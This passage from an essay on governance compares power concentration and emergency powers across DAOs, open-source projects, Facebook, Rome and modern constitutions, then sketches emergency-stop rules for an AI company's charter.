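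Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs*, counted how many participants it would take to outvote everyone else in 21 projects governed by token votes. In 17 of them, fewer than ten participants held a majority of the voting power, and in 12 of those 17, three or fewer did. The exchange Uniswap had 368,193 token holders, but 11 delegates held most of the votes.

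Barbereau, Smethurst and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralised Finance's timocratic governance*, studied nine financial projects up to August 2021 and counted token holders instead of delegates. In eight projects, fewer than 100 addresses held a majority of the tokens. At UMA, one of the most concentrated, five addresses were always enough for a majority. In most projects, fewer than 1% of holders took part in a typical recent vote.

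*Systematizing DAO Governance* has the largest recent sample, with 54 projects. In the median project, the largest delegate has about 42% of the delegated votes and the top two together have more than half. Many projects set a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a decision to count, which is meant to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone. In 24 of the 38 projects where the delegates could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone. In another 11 projects, the quorum was larger than the total delegated vote, so nothing could pass until more holders took part.

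The samples and measures differ too much to show whether concentration is rising. Barbereau and colleagues saw it increase soon after most tokens were launched. Feichtinger and colleagues saw it fall slightly. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) also reports a slight fall at Uniswap between 2020 and 2022, although the largest voter there still cast 46% of the votes on average.

Addresses also don't correspond exactly to people. One person can use many addresses, which makes control look more widely spread than it is, while an exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at a single address. In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues could not identify about a third of the top voters in four large projects. The voters they identified were mostly individuals, followed by blockchain companies, and included student societies and venture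 capital firms. Because so many voters are unidentified, outsiders often cannot tell how much of the vote a founder controls.

Concentrated votes do not prove that anyone is using them to dominate a project. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) cites research showing that people with enough votes to change an outcome rarely do so. Low turnout may also mean most holders are content. But if a founder and two investors can outvote everyone else, the other holders' formal control depends on those three choosing not to.

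### Why one vote per token favours insiders

Founders and early investors start with a large share because the founders decide who gets the first tokens. At the lending service Compound, 49.95% of the tokens went to the team and investors. At UMA, 63.5% went to the team, early investors and a small group of early promoters. Projects often give tokens to users, but *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) points out that these giveaways favour people who joined early and usually give more to those who invested more.

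Low turnout then magnifies the insiders' share. Suppose insiders hold a fraction a of the tokens and always vote, while only a fraction t of the other tokens vote. The insiders have a majority if

a > t(1 − a), or a > t/(1 + t).

If holders of 10% of the other tokens vote, insiders need only about 9% of all tokens to win. If insiders hold 40%, a proposal they support fails only if holders of more than two thirds of the other tokens vote against it.

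Small holders have good reason not to vote. Barbereau and colleagues note that voting on Ethereum often cost more than $10 in fees. If a proposal would raise the token's value by 1%, someone with $100 of tokens would gain $1, so voting would not be worth the fee even if her vote decided the result. Someone with $1 million of tokens would gain $10,000. UMA refunded the fees and paid people to vote, but only about 0.5% of holders did.

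Rules intended to make voting secure can also exclude people. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 projects, 36 of which required holders to register their tokens before voting. In 32 of those 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. At Uniswap they had registered 19.2% of all tokens, so people with just under 10% of the total could outvote everybody else who had registered. Fifteen projects also made voters lock up their tokens for a set period, which is harder for people who may need the money. Five let holders register tokens they had not yet fully earned. Such tokens mostly belong to staff, and companies normally give the equivalent shares no vote.

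*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that delegation, which could help small holders by letting them pool their votes, had not done so in five large projects. Their Gini coefficients for voting power were above 0.94, close to the maximum of 1. In most of the projects that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, most of the voting power belonged to delegates who got more than half their votes from a single holder. Many of these delegates were probably large holders who had delegated to themselves because the rules required it before they could vote.

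The Ethereum Name Service, which sells readable names for blockchain addresses, did better. It required people to choose a delegate when they claimed their free tokens, and about 60% of holders were then represented in an average vote. The choice took little effort because holders were already filling in a form.

Yearn Finance gave all its first tokens to users and contributors and none to investors, but voting power soon became about as concentrated as in other projects. More than 60% of holders voted on its first proposal, but turnout collapsed once exchanges listed the token and people could buy it as an investment.

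Synthetix used quadratic voting, in which a person's votes equal the square root of her tokens. It took more than 4,400 addresses to form a majority. Someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes, but if she divides the tokens equally among 100 addresses, each address has 10 votes and she has 1,000 in total. The method therefore works only if the project can tell which addresses belong to the same person.

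### Arbitrum's first budget

Arbitrum is a network that makes Ethereum payments cheaper by processing them separately and recording the results on Ethereum. On 16 March 2023, its developers announced that control was passing to the holders of a new token, ARB. The holders would control software upgrades, the network's income and a large treasury. They could also elect and remove the directors of a new Arbitrum Foundation and the members of an emergency council. A week later, users began to receive tokens, more than a billion in total.

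The first proposal put to token holders would have given the Arbitrum Foundation 750 million ARB, or 7.5% of the supply, worth about $1 billion. During the vote, holders learned that the Foundation already had the tokens and had begun to spend them, as CoinDesk's *Arbitrum Foundation Sold ARB Tokens Ahead of 'Ratification' Vote; ARB Falls* (2023) reported. The Foundation had lent 40 million ARB and converted 10 million into other money, according to Blockworks' *Arbitrum Walks Back $1B Proposal*.

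The Arbitrum Foundation said the vote was meant to ratify decisions it had already made. It described a "chicken and egg" problem, because somebody had to set the voting rules and appoint the first directors before there were any token holders to ask. That is a good argument for choosing the initial rules in advance, but a weaker one for spending the money, since the Foundation could have waited until the vote ended. It also admitted that its published chart had counted the Foundation's own tokens as part of the holders' treasury. People who bought ARB relying on that chart thought they would control money that the Foundation had set aside for itself.

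The Block's *Arbitrum to break up $1 billion proposal after backlash* (2023) reported that the Foundation backed down within days and agreed to split the proposal into parts and hold new votes. One token holder then proposed that the Foundation return 700 million ARB to the treasury as a symbolic gesture, to confirm that token holders had the final say. That proposal lost, with 84% of the votes against and under 15% in favour, according to ForkLog. Some opponents thought another proposal, AIP-1.1, already dealt with the problem.

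Under Arbitrum Foundation's *AIP-1.1*, the Foundation kept the 700 million tokens but would release them gradually over four years, on a schedule that token holders could change. The Foundation also set a first-year budget of $36 million and promised to report on its spending twice a year. According to Coinlive, a companion measure cut the number of tokens needed to put a proposal to a binding vote from 5 million to 1 million. A proposal still needed support from holders of tokens worth more than $1 million at the time.

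The holders approved AIP-1.1, but their vote did not move any tokens. According to Tally, a website that hosts such votes, the vote changed one entry in a program from "false" to "true" to record their approval, and the Foundation then had to transfer the tokens itself. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO locks up 770 million in ARB tokens into vesting contract* reported that it did. Until then, the holders had formal control of the money and the Foundation had practical control. Afterwards, the holders had some formal and some practical control.

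Three years later, in 2026, the Arbitrum Foundation asked the holders for another year's funding of $16 million, 1,700 ether and 230 million ARB. About two thirds of votes supported the request in the preliminary vote, which ended on 4 June, according to DefiLlama's *Arbitrum DAO*. Holders cast about 200 million votes, equal to 2% of the original 10 billion tokens. Critics on the foundation's forum objected that the request set no measurable targets.

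The holders made a real gain in 2023, because a foundation that has to ask for money is more accountable than one that can take it without asking. But the Foundation also pays to keep the network running, and it expected technical costs to make up 54% of its spending in 2027. If the holders had refused the request, they would have had to find another way to pay for the servers. The consequences of refusing limit their power to do so, just as they limited Parliament's veto over the Crown's debts in Stasavage's account.

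### Bittensor

Bittensor applies the same ideas to AI. Its blockchain pays people in a coin called TAO for supplying computing power, training models or answering queries. Anyone can join, but in 2024 the network still relied heavily on the Opentensor Foundation, which Bittensor's founders had set up. Three Foundation employees, known as the Triumvirate, proposed software upgrades, and a Senate of twelve large participants voted on them. The Senate could block an upgrade but not propose one, so it could not remove a power that the Foundation wanted to keep.

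The Foundation also ran the computers that added new entries to the ledger. On 2 July 2024, a thief used a tampered copy of Bittensor's software to steal about $8 million in TAO from users' wallets. Within an hour, the Foundation had put the network into a "safe mode" in which it processed no payments. Most users were probably glad, since this kept the thief from taking more. But the Foundation had stopped everyone's payments without asking anybody, and it could have done so even if there had been no theft.

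Some control has since moved. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide newly issued TAO among the subnets. An upgrade that month replaced their decision with a formula based on the price of each subnet's own token. Participants could now direct money towards work they valued, but whoever controlled upgrades could still change the formula. In 2026 a dispute broke out over how much influence Bittensor's founder still had. Counting his coins would answer only part of that question, because a founder who can decide which software the network runs doesn't need to win a vote.

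### Python and WordPress

Open-source projects offer a comparison that doesn't involve tokens. Guido van Rossum released Python in 1991 and had the final say over changes to the language for the next 27 years. Other developers jokingly called him its "benevolent dictator for life". In July 2018, after a bitter argument over a small addition to the language, he announced he was stepping down. He did not name a successor or say how the project should choose one.

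Python's core developers, the people trusted to change its code, spent the next few months comparing seven systems of government. In December they voted to be governed by a five-member steering council. The core developers elect a new council after each major release and can dismiss it by a two-thirds vote. No more than two members may work for the same employer. Van Rossum won a seat on the first council and withdrew from the election for the second.

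The council used its authority in 2023 to approve one of the largest technical changes in Python's history, an optional version without the lock that stops a program from running several streams of Python instructions at once. Developers had argued about that lock for decades.

Python shows that a founder can give up control completely, but van Rossum had less to lose than most founders of AI companies. He was tired of the job, and having the final say over Python brought him work and criticism but no profits. In the earlier calculation, his gain from retaking control was small or negative, so the new rules have never had to stop him from trying.

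Matt Mullenweg co-founded WordPress, the software behind roughly two fifths of all websites, and runs Automattic, which sells WordPress services. In 2010 Automattic transferred the WordPress trademark to a nonprofit, the WordPress Foundation. Mullenweg was one of the Foundation's three directors, and the Foundation gave Automattic an exclusive licence to use the name commercially. Many people nonetheless took the transfer as a sign that no company would control the project.

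In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly attacked WP Engine, a competing company that hosts WordPress sites, for contributing too little to the project. Automattic had demanded 8% of WP Engine's revenue for use of the trademark. When WP Engine refused, Mullenweg cut it off from WordPress.org, where WordPress sites normally download updates and add-ons. He said that he personally owned WordPress.org, which many users had assumed belonged to the Foundation. In October WordPress.org also took over the page for one of WP Engine's most popular add-ons and replaced the add-on with its own version.

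The table shows who held the main assets at the time of the dispute.

| Asset | Python | WordPress |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Free for anyone to copy | Free for anyone to copy |
| Final say over changes | Elected council | Mullenweg |
| Name | Nonprofit with an elected board | Nonprofit, with exclusive commercial rights licensed to Automattic |
| Main site for downloads and add-ons | The same nonprofit | Mullenweg personally |
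| Paid developers | Many employers | Many employers, of which Automattic was the largest |

WP Engine had the right to copy the code, and within about a week it had built its own system for delivering updates. But it could not make other WordPress sites use that system. WP Engine sued, and in December 2024 a federal judge in California ordered Mullenweg and Automattic to restore its access and return the add-on's page while the case continued. The WordPress Foundation had not stopped Mullenweg before the court did, and the court acted at the request of a company that had enough money to sue and a business to protect.

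Mullenweg also faced little effective resistance from his own staff. He offered Automattic's employees at least $30,000 to leave if they disagreed with him, and 159 of them, about 8%, accepted. The offer removed many of the people most likely to object, the drawback of exit that Hirschman described.

An AI founder who gave a nonprofit the trademark and the published weights but personally kept the servers would be in much the same position as Mullenweg.

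### Facebook's user votes

Facebook offered its users a vote without giving them tokens, shares or servers. In February 2009 it changed its terms of service, and the new terms seemed to let it keep people's photographs and messages after they closed their accounts. After users protested, Mark Zuckerberg withdrew the change and promised them a say in future ones. If more than 7,000 users commented on a proposed change, Facebook would hold a vote. The result would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part, and advisory otherwise.

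About 665,000 of Facebook's more than 200 million users took part in the first vote, in April 2009. Roughly three quarters chose the new terms Facebook had proposed, and the company adopted them. The second vote, in June 2012, was a better test because users disagreed with the company. About 87% of the roughly 343,000 voters preferred the existing policies, but Facebook treated the result as advisory and introduced the new ones.

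In November 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish user votes on its rules, which led to one last vote that December. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them wanted to keep the existing rules. Facebook had about a billion users by then, so the result would have been binding only if some 300 million had voted. The company ended the votes and promised users other ways to comment.

Turnout in the Facebook vote was about 0.07%, which is not unusual when so many people are eligible. Barbereau and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of Uniswap token holders voted directly in recent rounds. Token projects count tokens towards the quorum, so a few large holders can reach it and decide for everyone. Facebook instead counted people and set the threshold so high that users always fell far short of it, which left every decision with the company.

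## Can emergency power be limited and handed back?

Votes by users or token holders take days or weeks, but an emergency may be over in minutes. In 2016, programmers had a repair ready for The DAO but had to wait for a vote, and the thief struck first. A system in which nobody can act quickly may fail when people most need it. But someone who can act quickly and also decides what counts as an emergency has a reason to declare one whenever the ordinary rules get in her way, and to prolong it. An AI company that keeps the power to stop its models faces the same dilemma.

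### The Roman dictatorship

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) calls the Roman Republic's dictatorship the first great experiment with states of emergency. In a crisis, the Senate could ask the two consuls, Rome's chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist giving somebody else such great power unless he thought the danger was real.

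A Roman dictator took office for a particular task, such as repelling an invasion or ending a revolt. He had vast military and police powers, including the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He had to leave within six months, and nobody could renew his term. Rome appointed about ninety dictators in three hundred years. By Ackerman's account, none of them broke the six-month rule or used his powers to name another dictator as he left.

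The Romans stopped appointing dictators of this kind after 202 BC. When the title returned, it went to generals who had won civil wars. Sulla marched his army on Rome, and in 82 BC a new law made him dictator with no time limit. He eventually resigned, but Julius Caesar, who also took power by force, became dictator for life in 44 BC. The old limits had worked while a dictator's soldiers were citizens who expected to go home after the campaign. By Sulla's time, many soldiers served for years and relied on their general for land and rewards. Their dependence gave him practical control that did not end with his term, and the Senate had no force to back a refusal.

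Ackerman thinks the Roman model would not suit a modern state, because voters choose experienced leaders and would find it odd to replace them just as a crisis began. An AI company has a similar problem, since its founder may understand the system better than any temporary replacement.

### A rising majority

Ackerman proposes letting the leader stay but making each extension of emergency power harder to obtain. He wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had in mind terrorist attacks that cause panic without threatening the state's existence. The government could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. To continue after that, it would need a simple majority, and then a larger majority every two months. The table applies his plan to a legislature with 100 members, all of whom vote.

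| Period | Votes needed to continue | Votes enough to end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | No vote yet |
| Next two months | 51 | 50 |
| Following two months | 60 | 41 |
| Following two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

Suppose 90 members support the emergency at the first vote, and support falls by five at each later vote. The government wins with 85 votes when it needs 60 and with 80 when it needs 70, but loses when it has 75 and needs 80. The emergency ends about six months after the first vote. If a simple majority were always enough, it would last about sixteen months.

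A government might try to let an emergency lapse and then declare a new one with a simple majority. Ackerman's plan prevents this by lowering the required majority only gradually after an emergency ends, at the same pace as it rose.

The rising majority also gives the government a reason to hide its mistakes, because it needs more and more support from its opponents. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. After the emergency, another opposition-led committee would investigate and publish a report within a year.

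South Africa's constitution contains a simpler version. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it once for up to three months, but every later extension needs a 60% vote. When Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's help. Supermajority rules in company charters can fail in the same way if one group holds enough votes.

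Poland has a stricter limit of 90 days, which parliament can extend once, for 60 more. Ackerman considers this a mistake because the danger may outlast the limit, which encourages the government to act illegally. He also concedes that no design would protect civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. In the example above, a new attack before each vote could keep support above 80 for years.

Other American constitutional lawyers disliked the whole approach. Tribe and Gudridge's reply, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), opens by criticising talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of grave peril.

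### What happens after governments declare emergencies

American law makes an emergency hard to end. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare one alone and renew it each year by giving notice. Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override a veto. In a chamber of 100, 34 members can keep an emergency going, whereas under Ackerman's plan, 21 members could eventually end it. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

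President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. Many long-running emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions that Congress supports, so their length does not prove abuse. But they show that requiring renewal does little to limit emergency power when the person who benefits from it decides whether to renew it.

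Nine out of ten constitutions provide for states of emergency, and at least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2019, according to *State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59% for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

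Neither figure proves that emergencies cause the decline. Suppose that fragile democracies have a 10% chance of eroding each year and stable ones 2%, whether or not they declare an emergency. If five in eight countries under an emergency are fragile, compared with one in four of the others, then 7% of the first group and 4% of the second will erode each year. Erosion is then 75% more common under an emergency even though the emergency has no effect. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but they can't measure a president's private plan to stay in power. Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse.

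Even when a crisis weakens a democracy, emergency powers may not be the main reason. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism does more damage by encouraging states to build up their means of repression and by poisoning democratic politics than it does through emergency powers.

Natural disasters offer a better test, because a government cannot cause an earthquake as an excuse to declare an emergency. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) examined disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and on what it gained by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, seize property or censor the press. Among disasters that affected similar numbers of people, more died where the constitution gave the government more emergency power, although one would expect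 the extra power to save lives.

Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves. This is plausible but unproven. Even if earthquakes strike at random, countries whose constitutions give leaders sweeping powers may differ from others in ways that could also explain the result, such as having worse hospitals or weaker building rules.

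Their other results suggest which limits matter. *State of Emergency* reports that countries take longer to return to normal when a declaration gives the executive more additional power. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) found that governments that could declare emergencies easily did so more often after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. Requiring more people to agree can also backfire. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful, and found that unlawful declarations were more likely where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them.

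These findings favour limiting the powers an emergency grants over requiring more people to consent to it. But Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that human rights suffered more after disasters where governments could declare emergencies easily.

A government that finds its emergency powers too restrictive may use other powers instead. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that 99 governments declared emergencies during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, while others relied on ordinary decrees. Argentina's president issued about 50 such decrees, and India imposed a national lockdown without involving parliament. South Africa used an ordinary disaster law instead of the constitutional clause that Ackerman admired. The law let a minister renew the measures each month without a vote in parliament, and the state of disaster lasted two years.

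Emergency measures can also prevent the people who are supposed to review them from doing so. Serbia's constitution requires parliament to confirm an emergency. Four days before declaring one in 2020, the government banned gatherings of more than 100 people, then argued that parliament could not meet.

### Security councils

Blockchain developers have tried to write limits on emergency power into software. Many networks have a security council, a small group that can change the system quickly if enough members sign. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets up a council of twelve. Token holders elect six members a year, normally for two-year terms. Nine members must sign any emergency action, which then takes effect at once. They may use this power only in a "true security emergency" and must later publish a report explaining what they did and why.

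Four members can block an action by refusing to sign. The constitution therefore advises against electing more than three people linked to one organisation. It does not stop members from serving on other networks' councils, and the Arbitrum Foundation noted that one elected firm, Gauntlet, also sat on those of Scroll and Polygon.

A high threshold makes abuse harder, but it also makes a quick response less certain. If each member independently has a 90% chance of being available within an hour, the council can find nine signers 97% of the time. If the chance is 70%, as it might be at night, the council succeeds only 49% of the time.

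Token holders can restrict the council's powers or abolish it, but the full procedure typically takes at least 42 days. During that time, nine council members can change any of the network's software, including the programs that carry out the token holders' decisions. The holders could therefore remove an honest council much more easily than one determined to stay.

Most of the Arbitrum Security Council's published emergency actions have been repairs. In September 2024 it fixed two flaws that could have stopped ordinary users from making payments (*Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*, 2024). In October 2025 it completed a repair about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation raised the alarm (*Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025). A May 2026 report describes a flaw in the voting system, in a program that all major changes approved by token holders must pass through.

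In April 2026, the council instead used its emergency power to freeze stolen funds. Thieves had taken about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a separate financial project, and held 30,766 ether of it on Arbitrum. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council replaced one of the network's programs with a version that could send a payment as if the thieves had authorised it, used that version to move the ether to a frozen address, and then restored the original program. The frozen ether was roughly a quarter of the amount stolen. It was worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

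Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum were grateful. But several asked what would stop the council from moving other people's money in less clear cases, since it had published no criteria for doing so. The constitution's example of an emergency is a critical vulnerability in one of Arbitrum's own networks, but this was a theft from someone else's project. By acting in a sympathetic case, the council had widened its power in practice without any change to the constitution's text.

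The council did hand the decision about the ether back to token holders. Only their vote could release it, and about 91% of the votes in May favoured giving it to a fund for the victims.

L2BEAT, a website that assesses networks built on Ethereum, tries to measure how far users must trust such councils. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* sets these conditions:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | At least eight members, and at least 75% must agree | May act only on errors that the software itself can detect |
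| Time to leave before an unwanted change | At least 7 days for changes made outside the council | At least 30 days, except for repairs to detected errors |

L2BEAT counts several keys held by one organisation as a single member and requires the council to disclose its members' names or pseudonyms. According to Base's *Security Council*, enough members to block a decision must also come from outside the company that runs the network. If six of eight members must approve a decision, at least three must be outsiders.

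An example of a Stage 2 error is two mathematical proofs that both appear valid but contradict each other. A program can detect this without human judgement, so the council cannot invent an emergency. A theft does not produce such a contradiction, so the same restriction would have prevented a Stage 2 council from freezing the Kelp ether, and the victims would have lost about $71 million.

Networks can also limit how long a council's power lasts. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* recommends emergency pauses that expire automatically, as they already do on several networks. ENS DAO's *Security Council* describes the Ethereum Name Service's council, which can cancel a harmful decision but cannot propose one. A dishonest council might cancel every attempt to remove it, so the designers let anyone end its power after two years. This expiry does not need the council's consent, which makes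 it much stronger than Arbitrum's right to abolish its council by vote.

### When a state steps in

The vote on the Kelp ether did not settle who would get it. A week earlier, the lawyer Charlie Gerstein had posted a court-authorised notice on Arbitrum's forum ordering the token holders not to move the money. His clients had won judgments against North Korea in American courts but never received payment. Investigators had linked the theft to North Korean hackers, so he argued that the ether was North Korean property and should go to his clients. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) warned that the order might block the transfer. The court then let the voting process go ahead but did not decide who owned the ether, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

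Under Arbitrum's constitution, token holders were supposed to make such decisions. But the constitution bound only the people who had accepted it, and a court did not have to defer to it.

In early 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. It then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which pressured military contractors to stop using Claude. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

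Nothing in Anthropic's charter could have prevented this, because the company's trust constrains its managers and has no authority over the government. The department's label made Anthropic's promise more expensive to keep, but the department did not take control of the model. A company with less money or fewer other customers might have given in. Government pressure can also give a founder who already wants to break a promise an excuse to do so.

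In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would stop weapons production, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' own executives kept running the mills, but on the government's behalf. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the president had no authority to do this, and Truman returned the mills the same day.

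The steel mill owners won their case almost eight weeks after Truman seized the mills. In that time, an AI company might have had to hand over a model, which the government could then copy. The owners won because Truman had acted without authority from Congress, so a company would have a much weaker case if Congress passed a law allowing the government to take over a model in an emergency. Even if a founder promises not to take back control herself, she therefore cannot promise that nobody else will take it.

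### An emergency stop for an AI company

Imagine an AI company whose founder runs it day to day, while seven independent trustees approve each new model. The company also needs a way to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Its charter could include these rules:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who declares an emergency? | Any three members of a five-person outside panel. The founder can ask for a declaration but has no vote. |
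| Who acts? | The head of operations, who has no vote either. |
| What is allowed? | Suspending a model, returning users to an earlier version or blocking particular accounts. Releasing or retraining a model, or changing anyone's powers, is not allowed. |
| When does it lapse? | After 72 hours, unless four trustees extend it for two weeks. Five can then extend it for a month, and six for each further month. |
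| Who reviews it? | An investigator chosen by a regulator, who sees all the records and publishes a report within 90 days. |

Suppose staff discover a flaw like the one in the earlier hospital example at 9 a.m. on Monday. By 11 a.m. three panel members have declared an emergency, and by noon the head of operations has returned every user to the previous version. The emergency would lapse on Thursday morning, so the trustees meet on Wednesday and extend it for two weeks. Engineers repair the model in ten days under the company's ordinary rules, and the trustees test and approve the new version as they would any other release.

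The founder cannot declare the emergency, just as a consul could not appoint himself. She also gains little by persuading the panel to declare one, because the emergency rules never allow a release. She would still need the trustees' approval to launch a new model before a competitor does. The panel's threshold is lower than that of Arbitrum's council because a suspension is easier to reverse than a change to the software. If each panel member has a 70% chance of being available, at least the three of five needed to act will be available 84% of the time.

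The design could still fail if an emergency cut the trustees off from the facts. Suppose hackers have stolen employees' passwords, and the head of operations blocks every account on the internal network, including the trustees'. This is allowed and, in this case, sensible. But the trustees must now decide whether to extend the emergency based only on the founder's description of events, which puts them in much the same position as Serbia's parliament. The founder also appoints the head of operations, who may find reasons to restore the trustees' access last. The company could reduce this risk by keeping a separate copy of its records that the trustees and the investigator can always reach, although hackers would then have another system to attack.

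The time limit could also put a dangerous model back into service. Suppose the engineers cannot fix the model. About seven weeks after the declaration, an extension needs the votes of six of the seven trustees. If two vote against it because customers are complaining and the company is losing money, the suspension ends and the flawed version returns. Ackerman's rising majority works for a government because the end of an emergency restores people's ordinary rights, but here it would expose people to the danger again.

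The charter could instead require the trustees to reapprove a suspended model before it returned. But then a suspension would never lapse on its own, and three panel members could remove a model indefinitely unless four trustees were willing to take responsibility for restoring it. That might be acceptable for a new model that few people use. If hospitals depended on the model, though, the panel would gain the leverage that comes with being able to shut down an essential service.
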